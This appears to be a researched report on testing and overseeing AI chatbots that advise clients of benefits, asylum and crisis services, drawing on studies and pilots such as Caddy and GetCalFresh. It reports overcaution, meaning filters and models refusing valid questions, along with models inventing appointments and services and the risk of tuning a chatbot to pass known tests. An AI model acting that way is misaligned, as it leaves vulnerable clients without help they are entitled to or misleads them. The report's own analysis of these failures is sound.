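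GPT-5.4's score fell from 81% with cooperative clients to 19% with clients who contradicted themselves. A contradictory client might say, "Thursday morning works for me, but I cannot do Thursday morning." The client would have given the true answer if asked, but the models rarely asked. Impatience did not affect GPT-5.4's score, but it caused errors in other models. When a client in the town of Brazil, Indiana, told GPT-4.1-mini to hurry, the model made up an appointment time, added a county and recommended the wrong service.

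These scores probably exaggerate some of the difficulty. Few real people contradict themselves as bluntly as the simulated clients. The scoring also accepted only one service for each need, though several might have suited a real client. On the other hand, the researchers removed more than half of the original directory, including many records with unclear opening hours or document requirements, and a live helpline has to deal with such records.

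Li and colleagues did not test human specialists on the same conversations, so the study does not show whether 67.5% is better or worse than what a 211 caller would get from a specialist.

The study also leaves out newer models, but these still make many mistakes on benefits questions. In October 2026, the top model on Vals AI's SNAP test, Claude Opus 5, met 76.9% of the criteria. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 met 70.6%, so a provider should test again before it upgrades. Vals AI's experts found that models did poorly on questions about local office procedures, questions about recent rule changes and questions that combine several rules. The models could search the web but had no access to agencies' internal manuals, so a good library of such documents might improve their results.

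### Errors that appear in one language only

Some providers add a safety filter, a second program that checks each answer against a written policy. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, tested whether such filters work as well in Farsi as in English. Its researchers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, and translated each into Farsi. Three language models answered all 60 versions. Three filters then scored the answers against a policy the researchers had written in both languages, and one of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, scored the same answers by hand.

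Human raters scored all three models lower in Farsi than in English. The gap was widest for Mistral Small, which averaged 3.55 out of 5 in Farsi and 4.10 in English. The FlowJudge filter scored the same model at about 4.7 in Farsi and 4.5 in English. A provider that relied on this filter would have concluded that its Farsi service was slightly better than its English one.

A second filter, Glider, was stricter but unstable. When the researchers changed only the language of the policy, Glider's score changed by two points or more on a five-point scale for between 22 and 32 of the 60 answers, depending on the model. The scores should have stayed the same because the policy's meaning had not changed. Glider also generated unfounded claims, including a criticism of one answer for misdescribing people the answer had not mentioned and, in another case, an assumption that the client was Syrian.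 Such claims were more common when the policy or the answer was in Farsi.

Filters can also block useful answers. One client asked in Farsi whether they could challenge a demand from the Croatian authorities to unlock their phone, and mentioned thinking of buying a new one. The third filter, which used GPT-5-nano, rejected the answer as guidance on evading the law. The researchers suggest that it had trouble telling the client's question from the model's answer.

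None of the filters could look anything up. When an Iranian in Milan asked how many days they had to appeal against an asylum refusal, the models gave figures of around 15 and 30 days, and their answers were inconsistent between English and Farsi. FlowJudge still rated an answer as factual and fully compliant. A filter like this would have approved the reply that misled Denise.

The study used only 30 questions and one human scorer, who was also an author. It ran two of the three filters just once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Even so, it gives a provider good reason to test its filters in every language it offers and to have fluent speakers read the answers. In Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, eight linguists did such a check on the same three models, making 655 evaluations in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish.

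### Types of error

Sorting failed answers by type helps a provider find the cause and choose the right fix. The table lists eight common types of error and a way to test for each.

| Error mode | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated rule | The tool gives a rule that has since changed | Ask about every rule that changed in the past year |
| Wrong jurisdiction | The tool gives another state's or country's rule | Ask the same question from two places with different rules |
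| Missed exception | The tool gives the general rule to a client whom an exception covers | Ask once as a client whom the exception covers and once as a client whom it does not |
| Lost detail | The tool drops or changes a fact that the client gave | Mention an important fact early and ask about it several messages later |
| Invented service | The tool names an organisation, phone number or form that does not exist | Ask for help in places with few services |
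| Unsafe reply to distress | The tool overlooks a sign of danger or gives advice that adds to it | Mention danger in the middle of an ordinary question |
| Over-commanding tone | The tool orders a client to do something optional | Ask staff to rate tone separately from accuracy |
| Refusal of a valid question | The tool declines a question it should answer | Ask ordinary questions that mention drugs, violence or deportation |

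A tool can keep giving an outdated rule even after a prominent change. A 2025 US law changed SNAP's work requirements and its rules for immigrants. Models did better on exceptions to the work requirements than on immigrant eligibility. Vals AI suggests this may be because people had discussed the work rules more online. When a tool gives a rule from the wrong jurisdiction, the error is easy to overlook because the answer is true somewhere else. In 2025, for example, a person with no income and $10,000 in the bank could qualify for SNAP in California but not in Texas.

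Missed exceptions tend to hurt people who are entitled to help. In the first round of tests by Simpson and colleagues, the model's only errors were refusing people who qualified. The researchers then told the model to check each exemption separately. Wrongful refusals in one set of 68 cases fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly accepted 20 applicants, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. A provider that changes a tool's instructions to fix one error should therefore repeat the whole test, not only the questions that failed.

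Better search can greatly reduce how often a tool invents services. *TRACE* (Hasan, Cure and Sarkar, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,000 artificial questions about roughly 800 food pantries in Kansas. With a basic text search, an average of 10.5% of answers named at least one pantry that was not in the directory. The share fell to 2.1% when the search used an index that linked each pantry to its location and opening hours. Some of the unlisted pantries may have been real, so the true rate of invention may be lower. The figures also don't count listed pantries that had closed.

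Software other than the language model can prevent some errors. In *PeerCoPilot*, the model picks out a client's age, income and savings, and fixed formulas then work out whether the client may qualify for benefits, so the result doesn't depend on the model reproducing the rules correctly. The formulas can still give the wrong result if the model picks out the wrong income, so the test has to check for wrong or missing details.

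The same answer can also be dangerous for one client and harmless for another. Mozilla.ai's researchers give the example of telling a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy, which could expose them to arrest or persecution. A tourist who had lost a passport would need that advice. Staff who know the client group have to write test questions for such cases, because a general safety test is unlikely to include them.

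### From test results to an error register

Suppose Denise's county had tested its chatbot before launch. Staff write 120 questions, word each one twice in English and once in Spanish, and ask every version five times. Of the 1,800 answers, 1,656 (92%) are right, 63 are wrong, 64 are incomplete and 17 are refusals.

Staff then group the 144 failures by what triggered them. Five patterns account for 116, and the other 28 are scattered. The county enters the five patterns in its error register:

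| Error mode and trigger | Frequency in the test | Likely harm | Safeguard | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed exception: a client whose benefits are about to stop asks how long she has to appeal | 51 of 60 answers | Months without benefits | Approved text with both deadlines; staff call back the same or next working day | Clients, under every answer on appeals; hearings staff; supplier |
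| Refusal of a valid question: a client asks in Spanish about applying after leaving a violent partner | 14 of 20 Spanish answers; none of 40 English answers | A client in danger gives up | Correct the filter; offer a Spanish-speaking adviser | Helpline staff; local domestic violence service; supplier |
| Outdated rule: a client asks about work requirements | 24 of 90 answers | An eligible client does not apply | Remove last year's guidance; add a review date to each document | Policy team; caseworkers |
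| Lost detail: a client mentions self-employment, then asks about income several messages later | 18 of 60 answers | A client reports the wrong income | Chatbot repeats the client's facts and asks her to confirm them | Clients, before the answer; caseworkers |
| Invented service: a client asks for a food pantry in a small town | 9 of 75 answers | A wasted journey and no food that day | Show only pantries from the checked directory | Helpline staff; supplier |

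Each error's frequency applies only to questions that contain its trigger, so the county multiplies it by the number of clients who ask such questions to estimate how many the error would affect. If 24 clients a month ask about an appeal just before their benefits stop, about 20 will receive the incomplete answer. If 300 ask for a pantry in a small town, about 36 will receive an invented one. The pantry error affects more people, but the county should fix the appeal error first because it could cost a household hundreds of dollars a month.

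The refusals in Spanish would have been easy to miss because they made up less than 1% of all answers and the same questions caused no trouble in English. The county found them because it recorded refusals and languages separately. A rarer error might not have appeared in a test of this size.

After each repair, staff run all 120 questions again and record the new result beside the old one. They keep the row even if the error is gone, because a model update or a new document could bring it back. They should also withhold some questions from the developers. Otherwise the developers may adjust the chatbot until it passes the questions they know, while a client who phrases hers differently still gets the wrong answer.

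Providers cannot adequately guard against some errors, and then have to narrow the tool or drop it. Social Security Scotland's chatbot mixed up guidance on different benefits even after staff changed its instructions. It also failed to account for facts about the situation, for example by recommending that a client already on the phone contact the agency. The 11 staff who tried it were mostly positive, and it handled simple guidance better than complex decisions. The project team nevertheless advised against a chatbot covering all the agency's operational guidance, and proposed looking into smaller tasks such as finding the right letter or form.

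## Deciding what a tool may do without staff approval

Once a provider knows where its tool goes wrong, it can decide which answers staff must see before clients do. It should decide this for each type of question, because the same chatbot may be reliable on office hours and dangerous on appeals. There are four possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the client gets | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
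| No AI | A reply from a person, or fixed text on how to reach one | Answer the question themselves |
| Staff approval before release | An AI draft that staff have checked | Read every draft |
| Direct answer with handover | An immediate AI answer, and a person if a trigger occurs | Take over some conversations and check a sample of the rest |
| Direct answer with sampling only | An immediate AI answer | Check a sample afterwards |

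What a tool may do without staff approval depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, whether the client could spot the error, how often the tool gets that type of question wrong, how distressed or dependent the client may be, and what help the client would otherwise get. Perron and colleagues propose a similar assessment, based on the sensitivity of the data, the degree of professional oversight and the possible effect on clients. They advise against simply labelling a use "high-stakes" or "low-stakes".

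### What makes an answer risky

How much harm a mistake does depends partly on how long it takes to undo. Denise got her money back after more than two months, but an asylum seeker who contacts their embassy on a chatbot's advice may have no way to undo the harm.

A source link lets the client check an answer only if the linked page contains the whole rule and the client can understand it. Clients also can't count on the tool to sound unsure when it lacks an answer. In 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested general chatbots on questions about public services. The chatbots rarely indicated when they lacked an answer, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

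Overall scores hide large differences between topics. The models that Vals AI tested met an average of 86% of the criteria on certification periods, which set how long a household can receive SNAP before renewing, but only 41% on denials. The averages come from only two questions on certification periods and three on denials, so a provider needs to run its own tests.

If a tool makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Suppose Denise's county corrects its answer on appeals and all 60 answers in the retest are right. The upper limit is 3/60, or 5%. The real uncertainty is greater because the 60 answers come from only four questions. If 24 clients a month ask about an appeal just before their benefits stop, a 5% error rate would mislead about one of them. The county would need about 300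 independent tests without a mistake to lower the limit to 1%.

Distressed clients may leave out important facts or follow advice they would normally question. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a briefing by the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans, cites research finding that common chatbots respond better to very low and very high suicide risk than to the levels in between. A tool that hands clients over to staff only when they make explicit statements about suicide would therefore miss some people at risk.

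An AI tool can answer some questions directly even when its clients are vulnerable. In May the International Rescue Committee (2026) launched Sarah, an AI career coach that guides survivors of human trafficking through set steps towards employment. Advice on a CV carries little risk, but a survivor may mention a threat while asking for it, so a tool like this needs a way to hand the conversation to staff.

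Requiring staff approval can also harm more clients than it protects. Suppose 200 clients ask about appeals in the weeks before their benefits stop, and the tool would mislead ten of them. Reviewers who catch 70% of misleading answers would stop seven and miss three. But if replies arrive the next day and eight clients write on the evening of their deadline, those eight will hear too late. Approval would then fail about 11 clients, compared with ten without it. The county can avoid both problems by showing clients text that staff approved in advance and then having someone call them.

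### Assigning each type of question

A provider can turn these considerations into a procedure:

1. Reserve decisions about a person for staff. These include whether a household qualifies for benefits and where a child should live.
2. Require staff approval if a wrong answer could do serious harm that is hard to undo and the client could not spot the mistake. If approval would take too long, show approved text at once and have staff follow up.
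3. Allow direct answers with handover if most clients can safely use the answer but some will need a person. Write down the triggers, and make sure someone is available to respond.
4. Allow direct answers with sampling only if mistakes are rare and do little harm, or clients can easily spot and correct them.
5. Compare the result with the help clients get now. If the new arrangement would leave them worse off, change it.
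6. Add up the staff hours. If there are too few, reduce what the tool does.

The first step still allows a chatbot to explain eligibility rules. Propel notes that a model judged only on accuracy might refuse every question about SNAP eligibility, since the client never supplies all the facts and only state staff can decide. That would not help someone wondering whether to apply. Florida lawmakers have budgeted for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Under this procedure, such a system could at most suggest that someone apply.

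Denise's county might assign its questions like this:

| Question or task | Main considerations | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| When is the office open? | Little harm; easy to check | Direct answer with sampling only |
| Which documents do I need? | A missing document delays the claim | Direct answer; handover if the client lacks a document |
| How long do I have to appeal before my benefits stop? | Months without benefits; the deadline may be that night | Approved text at once; handover for a call back |
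| Should I withdraw my application now that my wages have gone up? | The client may give up money she is due; the answer depends on several facts | Staff approval before release |
| Can I apply alone after leaving a violent partner? | Possible danger and distress | Approved text at once; immediate offer of an adviser |
| Does this household still qualify? | State staff must decide | No AI |

A new tool should start with more staff approval than the county expects to need eventually. Staff can record which drafts contain errors, and the county can relax the rules for a type of question once it has enough evidence. Signpost planned a similar approach for 2025. Its team would study failures in its pilots to set standards for when AI should answer and when it should defer to a moderator, then use a "go/no-go" test for direct answers to clients. In 2026 the International Rescue Committee still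 described Signpost's AI as support for moderators.

### Whether some uses should be off limits

Some people argue that no safeguard makes AI acceptable for certain work. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) say that the most effective way to limit harm in public benefits is to ask whether an algorithm suits the situation at all, and to avoid it if not. They want people who currently receive benefits to have a say in that decision. In *AI Ethics Recommendations for Case Managers at OLHSA*, Coyne (2026) advises a Michigan social-service agency not to use chatbots when clients first make contact, because reaching a live person builds trust.

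The argument is strongest in crisis counselling. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) cites an Australian survey of the public and of people who use Lifeline, a crisis service. Both groups overwhelmingly preferred a real person, and about half of all respondents said that knowing about automation would make them less likely to contact the service. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed. But if even a small share of those respondents stayed away, the harm would not appear in the helpline's chat logs. Samaritans also warns that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and a chatbot may then give out information about suicide methods.

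Others reply that many people in crisis have nobody to talk to. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) criticises general chatbots that answer a person in crisis with a refusal or a standard hotline number. A teenager who has just described their distress for the first time might take this as a rejection and not ask for help again. Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to ask directly about risk, stay supportive and help the person take a next step, such as practising a call to a crisis line.

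*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this view from a survey of 53 US adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis. About a third said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time, and a similar share feared that people would judge them. More than half had never tried a helpline. Although 79% were satisfied with the AI, the survey included only people who had chosen to use it, and it did not measure whether they became safer. Both papers had several authors who worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot.

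The two sides agree that human support matters. Kaveladze and colleagues say a chatbot should tell people that trained human supporters are more reliable, and the 16 mental health experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed stressed human connection. Samaritans reports that some people with experience of suicide or self-harm regard chatbots as "better than nothing", especially out of hours. It wants the government to shorten waiting times so that people don't have to rely on chatbots. That would be a better solution, but it won't help someone who needs support now and finds the helpline closed.

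What AI should do when no person is available remains in dispute. None of these sources compares people who reached a chatbot in a crisis with similar people who reached a closed line. Until someone makes that comparison, a helpline has good reason to keep AI-written replies away from clients in crisis whenever a counsellor can answer. Out of hours, it can show fixed text with the phone numbers of services that are open. A helpline that wants AI to write replies to these clients out of hours should run a trial in which counsellors watch the conversations live.

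A ban also needs enforcement. Crisis Text Line uses AI for triage and training but has human counsellors handle every conversation. But volunteers there told Neville that they used ChatGPT on their own initiative, and one described pasting in parts of real conversations.

In child protection, the evidence varies with the task the AI performs. OVIC, the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, examined a case in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). The worker had used ChatGPT to help draft a court report about a young child whose parents faced charges related to sexual offences. The court report contained inaccurate personal information and played down the risks to the child, according to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*. The outcome of the case did not change. The regulator ordered the department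 to block ChatGPT and several similar tools for two years, according to HRD's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH*.

Two randomised trials of predictive algorithms had better results. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills gave some workers algorithmic support in choosing which reports of maltreatment to investigate. They found that, in a sample of 4,681, this support reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the highest-risk children received services or went into foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The study found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

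These trials are good evidence against banning every algorithm from child protection. They don't support letting AI make decisions, because people made the decisions in both trials. They also provide little evidence about AI-written reports, because the tools estimated risk and did not write about families.

The case for deploying AI to give benefits advice is that clients will use AI anyway. Vals AI reports that callers to state SNAP offices routinely wait more than an hour, and that people are already asking ChatGPT and Claude the same questions. Jeannie Annan, the IRC's research chief, told Beaty that she did not want the people the IRC serves to be "left behind". But a provider's own chatbot is not necessarily safer than a general one, and clients may trust it more because it carries the agency's name. The provider can ask both chatbots its test questions and compare the answers.

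### GetCalFresh, a deliberately narrow chatbot

Code for America's GetCalFresh helped Californians apply for CalFresh, the state's version of SNAP. Requests for help rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the nonprofit had only a small support team. Code for America's *Human-Centered, Machine-Assisted* describes the chatbot the nonprofit built to answer some of these requests.

The team began with messages that staff already answered with standard replies, such as "I lost my EBT card" (the card that holds a client's benefits) and "What is my case number?" The chatbot answered only when it could match a message to one of these replies with high confidence. If the client wrote back, the message went straight to staff. Staff could also use a dashboard to review everything the chatbot had done and correct it.

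This design prevented invented rules and phone numbers, but the chatbot could still choose the wrong reply. Someone who wrote that the county was cancelling her benefits might receive instructions for cancelling an application. Any response she sent went to a person, so she could correct the mistake by writing back. But a client in Denise's position, who had no reason to doubt the reply, would not have written back.

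When the backlog grew, staff could lower the required precision so that the chatbot answered more messages. That saves time but can multiply mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers 200 messages a day and gets 98% right, so four answers are wrong. If staff lower the required precision and it answers 400 with 92% right, 32 are wrong. The extra mistakes would come on the team's busiest days, when staff have the least time to check the dashboard. A provider with such a setting should decide beforehand which types of question staff may lower it for, and exclude appeals and terminations.

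Code for America's account gives no error rate, so it shows how to limit a chatbot but not how well the limits worked. Vince Dorie, the data scientist who helped build the chatbot, expected the project to be temporary. California has since replaced GetCalFresh with its own site, BenefitsCal. *GetCalFresh sunset* (2025), a notice from the Californian legal aid organisation LSNC, describes a plan for GetCalFresh to stop sending applications after 30 September 2025 but keep a live chat for general information. Code for America's *Shoulder to Shoulder* confirms that live chat support would continue but does not mention the chatbot.

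### How much staff time the arrangements need

A provider that receives 400 questions a day and spends three minutes reviewing each answer needs 20 staff hours a day for review. If each reviewer can spend five hours a day on this work, the provider needs four reviewers.

Twenty hours is too few, because questions do not arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average wait before a review starts is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average review time, where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average three minutes, the wait is 12 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 57 minutes at 95%. Several reviewers who share a queue can keep waits shorter, but delays still rise steeply as the reviewers near full capacity. To keep its reviewers busy no more than 80% of the time, the provider needs 25 hours of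 reviewer time a day.

Suppose demand doubles to 800 questions a day and the provider still has 20 staff hours. Reviewers who read every answer have 90 seconds for each. If they still spend three minutes on each, 400 clients a day get no reply. After five days, 2,000 are waiting, and clearing that backlog alone would take 100 staff hours. Rushing is risky even with simple questions, because wrong suggestions reduce staff accuracy most on those. Supervisors' time was also a bottleneck for Caddy at Citizens Advice.

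Demand for real services can nearly double. Calls to 988, the US suicide and crisis line, rose by about 87% between July 2022 and September 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Staffing can fall at the same time. A California official told Code for America that half the county posts were vacant during the pandemic surge. If demand doubled and half the reviewers left, each answer would get 45 seconds of review time.

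Sorting questions by risk saves much of this time. The table shows how the provider might handle 800 questions. The answers that still need approval take longer than average to review because staff no longer review the easy ones.

| Arrangement | Questions a day | Staff work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer with sampling only | 480 | Check 5%, at 2 minutes each | 0.8 |
| Direct answer with handover | 200 | Take over 15%, at 10 minutes each | 5.0 |
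| Staff approval before release | 100 | Review all, at 5 minutes each | 8.3 |
| No AI | 20 | Answer all, at 15 minutes each | 5.0 |
| Total | 800 | | 19.1 |

The total fits within 20 hours, but staff would be busy 96% of the time, with long waits at peak hours. The total also excludes checks on the conversations that staff do not take over. If 30% rather than 15% of conversations in the second row needed a handover, the total would rise to 24.1 hours.

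*When AI Listens First* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a mental health helpline that accounts for congestion and abandoned calls. It finds that more accurate AI triage does not necessarily improve the service. For example, a tool that recognises more people at risk may transfer more of them to counsellors, and some callers may hang up as the queue grows.

The provider should therefore set a limit on the queue and decide in advance what to do when it is reached. It could bring in trained staff from other teams, or replace some AI answers with fixed text and a phone number. It should not move appeals from staff approval to sampling just because the office is busy, since a missed deadline does the client the same harm however busy staff are.

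## Staff review before an answer reaches the client

When staff must approve an answer before the client sees it, the provider has to decide who reviews it, what the reviewer sees and what happens to a bad draft. Caddy, the staff-assist tool at Citizens Advice, shows one way to organise this review. A group of the charity's offices in Greater Manchester built the first version in about four weeks. Since 2024 they have developed it with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government team that builds AI tools for public services.

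### One question's path through Caddy

Citizens Advice helped 2.8 million people in 2024, according to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. A trainee adviser with a difficult case used to message a supervisor, who identified the legal issue and suggested what to do. As demand grew, supervisors could not keep up with the messages.

Suppose a client named Omar phones because the government cut his Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. The decision is five weeks old, and he wants to know whether he can still challenge it.

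1. Omar explains the problem to an adviser. He never deals with Caddy himself.
2. The adviser types the question into Caddy, which runs inside the office's ordinary chat program.
3. Caddy searches GOV.UK and AdviserNet, Citizens Advice's own reference library, and drafts an answer with links. The draft gives the normal time limit for asking the government to reconsider, which is one month.
4. The draft goes to a supervisor. She knows that the government can accept a late request if there is a good reason, up to 13 months after the decision. She approves the draft and adds this point in a comment box.
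5. The adviser receives the draft and the comment together.
6. The adviser asks Omar why he is late, then explains his options in her own words.

If the supervisor rejects a draft, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. This is sensible, because an adviser with a client on the line might otherwise rely on a fluent draft that her supervisor thinks is wrong.

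### What the trial measured

i.AI ran a randomised trial that compared advisers who had Caddy with a control group. The results cover more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used the tool, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Stanford Justice Innovation describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six offices.

The incubator's summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of drafts were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. An approved answer came back in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's issue. These last two results are self-reported, and an adviser can be confident in a wrong answer. The published results don't include the number of advisers in each group or the number of wrong answers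 that supervisors approved.

The reports of time saved are hard to reconcile. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) says that the average call fell from eight minutes to four. Stanford Justice Innovation says that response times fell from ten minutes to four. If an approved answer takes four minutes, a call in which the client waits for one must last longer. The average call could still be four minutes if most calls did not need Caddy, or if advisers phoned clients back. Caddy probably did save time, but a provider should not assume calls will be half as long when it plans staffing.

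Stanford Justice Innovation also treats the 80% approval rate as an accuracy rate, saying that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten. The two rates can differ because supervisors sometimes approve wrong drafts and sometimes revise right ones. Here are two invented offices, each with 1,000 drafts and a catch rate of 70%:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts that supervisors approve | 770 | 725 |
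| Wrong drafts that supervisors approve | 30 | 75 |
| Right drafts that supervisors revise or reject | 130 | 25 |
| Wrong drafts that supervisors revise or reject | 70 | 175 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the drafts | 90% | 75% |

Both offices would report an 80% approval rate, but office B's advisers receive more than twice as many wrong answers. The rate would also rise if supervisors grew tired and stopped reading closely, so a provider could mistake worse supervision for a better tool. An approved draft can also mislead when everything in it is true. Without his supervisor's comment, Omar might have concluded from his draft that he was too late.

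To measure accuracy, the provider needs experts to check a random sample of approved and rejected drafts without knowing what the supervisor decided. The experts should also check answers that advisers found without the tool. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) defines quality as accuracy compared with a person doing the same task, but i.AI has not published that comparison for Caddy. The paper also mentions that people in control groups have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool being tested, which can make it look less useful than it is. Assigning whole offices to one group or the other reduces this problem.

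### Vague questions, missing sources and slow approvals

One of three problems the pilot revealed was that Caddy gave poorer answers when advisers asked vague or incomplete questions. The team planned to train advisers to ask better questions and to have Caddy ask follow-up questions. A supervisor can only partly make up for a vague question. If the adviser types "Can my client appeal?" and leaves out the date of the decision, the supervisor may approve an answer that is right for most people but wrong for this client. The supervisor needs to see the facts of the case as well as the question.

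Caddy's two sources were high quality but did not always cover specialised benefits and debt cases. The team considered adding more sources, which would mean more pages to keep up to date. A supervisor reviewing a draft on a specialised topic has to search beyond the links under it, because the relevant exception may not be on either website.

The third problem was waiting for supervisors. Caddy reduces the work of researching and typing an answer, but a supervisor must still approve every draft. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team began exploring this for experienced advisers.

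### Should advisers approve their own answers?

An experienced adviser can often judge an answer about a standard form as well as her supervisor can. Letting her do so gives the client a quicker reply and leaves the supervisor more time for difficult cases. A three-month trial at England's Department for Education offers some support for this. According to *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*, by dxw, the digital agency that worked on the trial, an AI assistant helped experts find the relevant parts of national guidance but could not supply the judgement itself. The experts then combined that guidance with their own local knowledge.

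But dxw also says that users must be able to recognise inaccurate answers, and an adviser often asks Caddy because she does not know the rule. Her experience may not help if she has spent ten years on debt and the question is about housing. She also has a client waiting, which gives her a reason to approve quickly. Low-risk questions are also hard to identify in advance, and Omar's looked like a simple request for a time limit.

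Organisations in the UK need official accreditation to give immigration advice. Stuart Pearson, who leads innovation at the Greater Manchester offices, says in SCVO's *Building Caddy* that Caddy meets this requirement because a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates every answer. This justification would no longer apply if unaccredited advisers approved immigration answers themselves.

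On balance, it is reasonable to let an adviser approve drafts without a supervisor on a short list of topics where she has shown good judgement. The office can test this first. For a few weeks, the adviser records whether she would approve each draft, and the supervisor then decides without seeing her choice. If the adviser would have approved 300 drafts on a topic and the supervisor finds no serious mistakes in them, the true rate of serious mistakes is probably below 1%, assuming the supervisor would have noticed them. Appeals, deadlines, immigration and safety should stay off the list. Supervisors should also keep checking a sample of the answers that advisers approve.

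The Citizens Advice team also wants to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that need no further review, and might later use it in a client-facing chatbot for basic questions. It could work much like GetCalFresh's standard replies. Each answer would need a date for its next review and a note of which clients it applies to, because an answer can be right for one client and wrong for another. The draft about Omar's one-month limit, for instance, would have been accurate for a client who asked in week three.

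Caddy now supports more than 40 Citizens Advice offices, and over 70 more are waiting for it, according to the incubator's *Building better frontline services*. Its "90% approval rating" measures advisers' opinion of the tool, not the share of drafts that supervisors approve. According to the same page, Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed", whereas originally a supervisor had to review every one. If some answers are no longer reviewed, the trial results don't apply to the whole service, because i.AI tested Caddy with the supervisor's check in place.

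### Debt-advice letters checked by the adviser who took the call

The Money Advice Trust, a British charity that runs the phone service National Debtline, tried using AI to draft the letter that clients receive after a call, with the adviser who took the call checking the draft. The letter confirms the advice and lists what to do next. The charity's automated letters had been long and generic, so it built a tool that drafts a personal letter from the call transcript and the client's record.

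Twenty advisers took part in each of two pilots. For each letter they answered four questions about faults, with these results from Money Advice Trust's *Using AI to personalise customers' “Confirmation of Advice” letters* (2026):

| What advisers found | First pilot (191 letters) | Second pilot (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| The letter misstated the advice | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| It left out something it should have included | 13.2% | 13.2% |
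| It included something it should not have | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Its language was faulty or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| None of these faults | 34.6% | 46.2% |

The letters improved between the pilots, except that they left things out just as often. Omissions may be harder to fix because the model has to work out which parts of a long call mattered.

Advisers also marked each letter green if it was ready to send, amber if it needed an edit of less than two to three minutes, and red if a quick edit would not be enough. Joseph (2026), the charity's director of strategy, reports in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that over 45% of letters were ready to send and a further 47% needed only minimal edits. The remaining 7.3% were red. The charity has not published what was wrong with them, so it is unclear whether they contained dangerous advice or were too muddled to repair.

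Some letters rated green or amber also had serious faults. Nearly 19% of letters in the second pilot misstated the advice, but only 7.3% were rated red, so advisers must have rated more than one letter in ten green or amber despite such an error. The amber rating is based on how long a letter takes to fix, which has little to do with how much harm the mistake would cause. For example, a letter might tell a client to pay her credit card before her council tax. An adviser could swap the two in ten seconds, but a client who followed the uncorrected letter could end up with enforcement agents at her door.

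Advisers still have to check every letter, even if 45% are ready, because they cannot tell which ones are ready without reading them. Any time saved comes from writing less, and the pilots did not compare the total time with that of the old system.

Because the adviser took part in the call, she can notice if the letter leaves out the client's second debt, which a supervisor who sees only the draft would miss. But the pilots tested whether the letter repeated her advice correctly, not whether the advice was right. If she gave the wrong time limit on the phone, an accurate letter will repeat it, and she will probably approve it. A second adviser should therefore compare some letters with the official guidance. After several calls in a row, the first adviser may not remember exactly what she said, so she may also need the transcript beside the letter.

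The charity has not yet decided how much human oversight the finished service will have. Joseph says staff must always review the letters. More than half of the letters in the second pilot contained at least one fault, so checking only a sample would not be enough.

### Signpost's four criteria

Signpost's moderators review AI drafts before using them. Signpost looked at the measures that businesses use for chatbots and found them unsuitable, since they were designed around efficiency and the satisfaction of paying customers. It based its own four criteria mainly on the principles its moderators already followed:

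- Trauma-informed: the reply matches the client's tone and offers appropriate emotional support.
- Client-centred: it uses simple language and deals first with what matters most to this client, instead of pasting in standard text.
- Safety, or "do no harm": it protects confidentiality, avoids stereotypes and political opinions, and refers the client to an expert when necessary.
- Managing expectations: it is open about what the chatbot can do, does not promise that other organisations will solve the problem, and avoids giving orders.

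Signpost began with the first three. It added the fourth after its protection officers, who look after clients' safety, objected to the chatbot's commanding tone. A chatbot has only the information the client has typed, so it may order a woman to report her landlord to the police when she has no residence permit. An order also suggests that the step will work, which is why it belongs with expectations. Signpost prefers to say that contacting an organisation "would be a good first step".

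Gentle wording can also mislead when a step is required. If a caseworker had told Denise that requesting a hearing by 31 March "would be a good first step", she might still have waited for her payslips. The reviewer should leave choices to the client but state deadlines as facts and explain what the client loses by missing them.

Signpost considered making accuracy a separate criterion but decided that its four criteria already covered some of it. Reviewers should score accuracy separately for advice on benefits or asylum, because a reply could be kind, clear and modest and still give the wrong appeal deadline.

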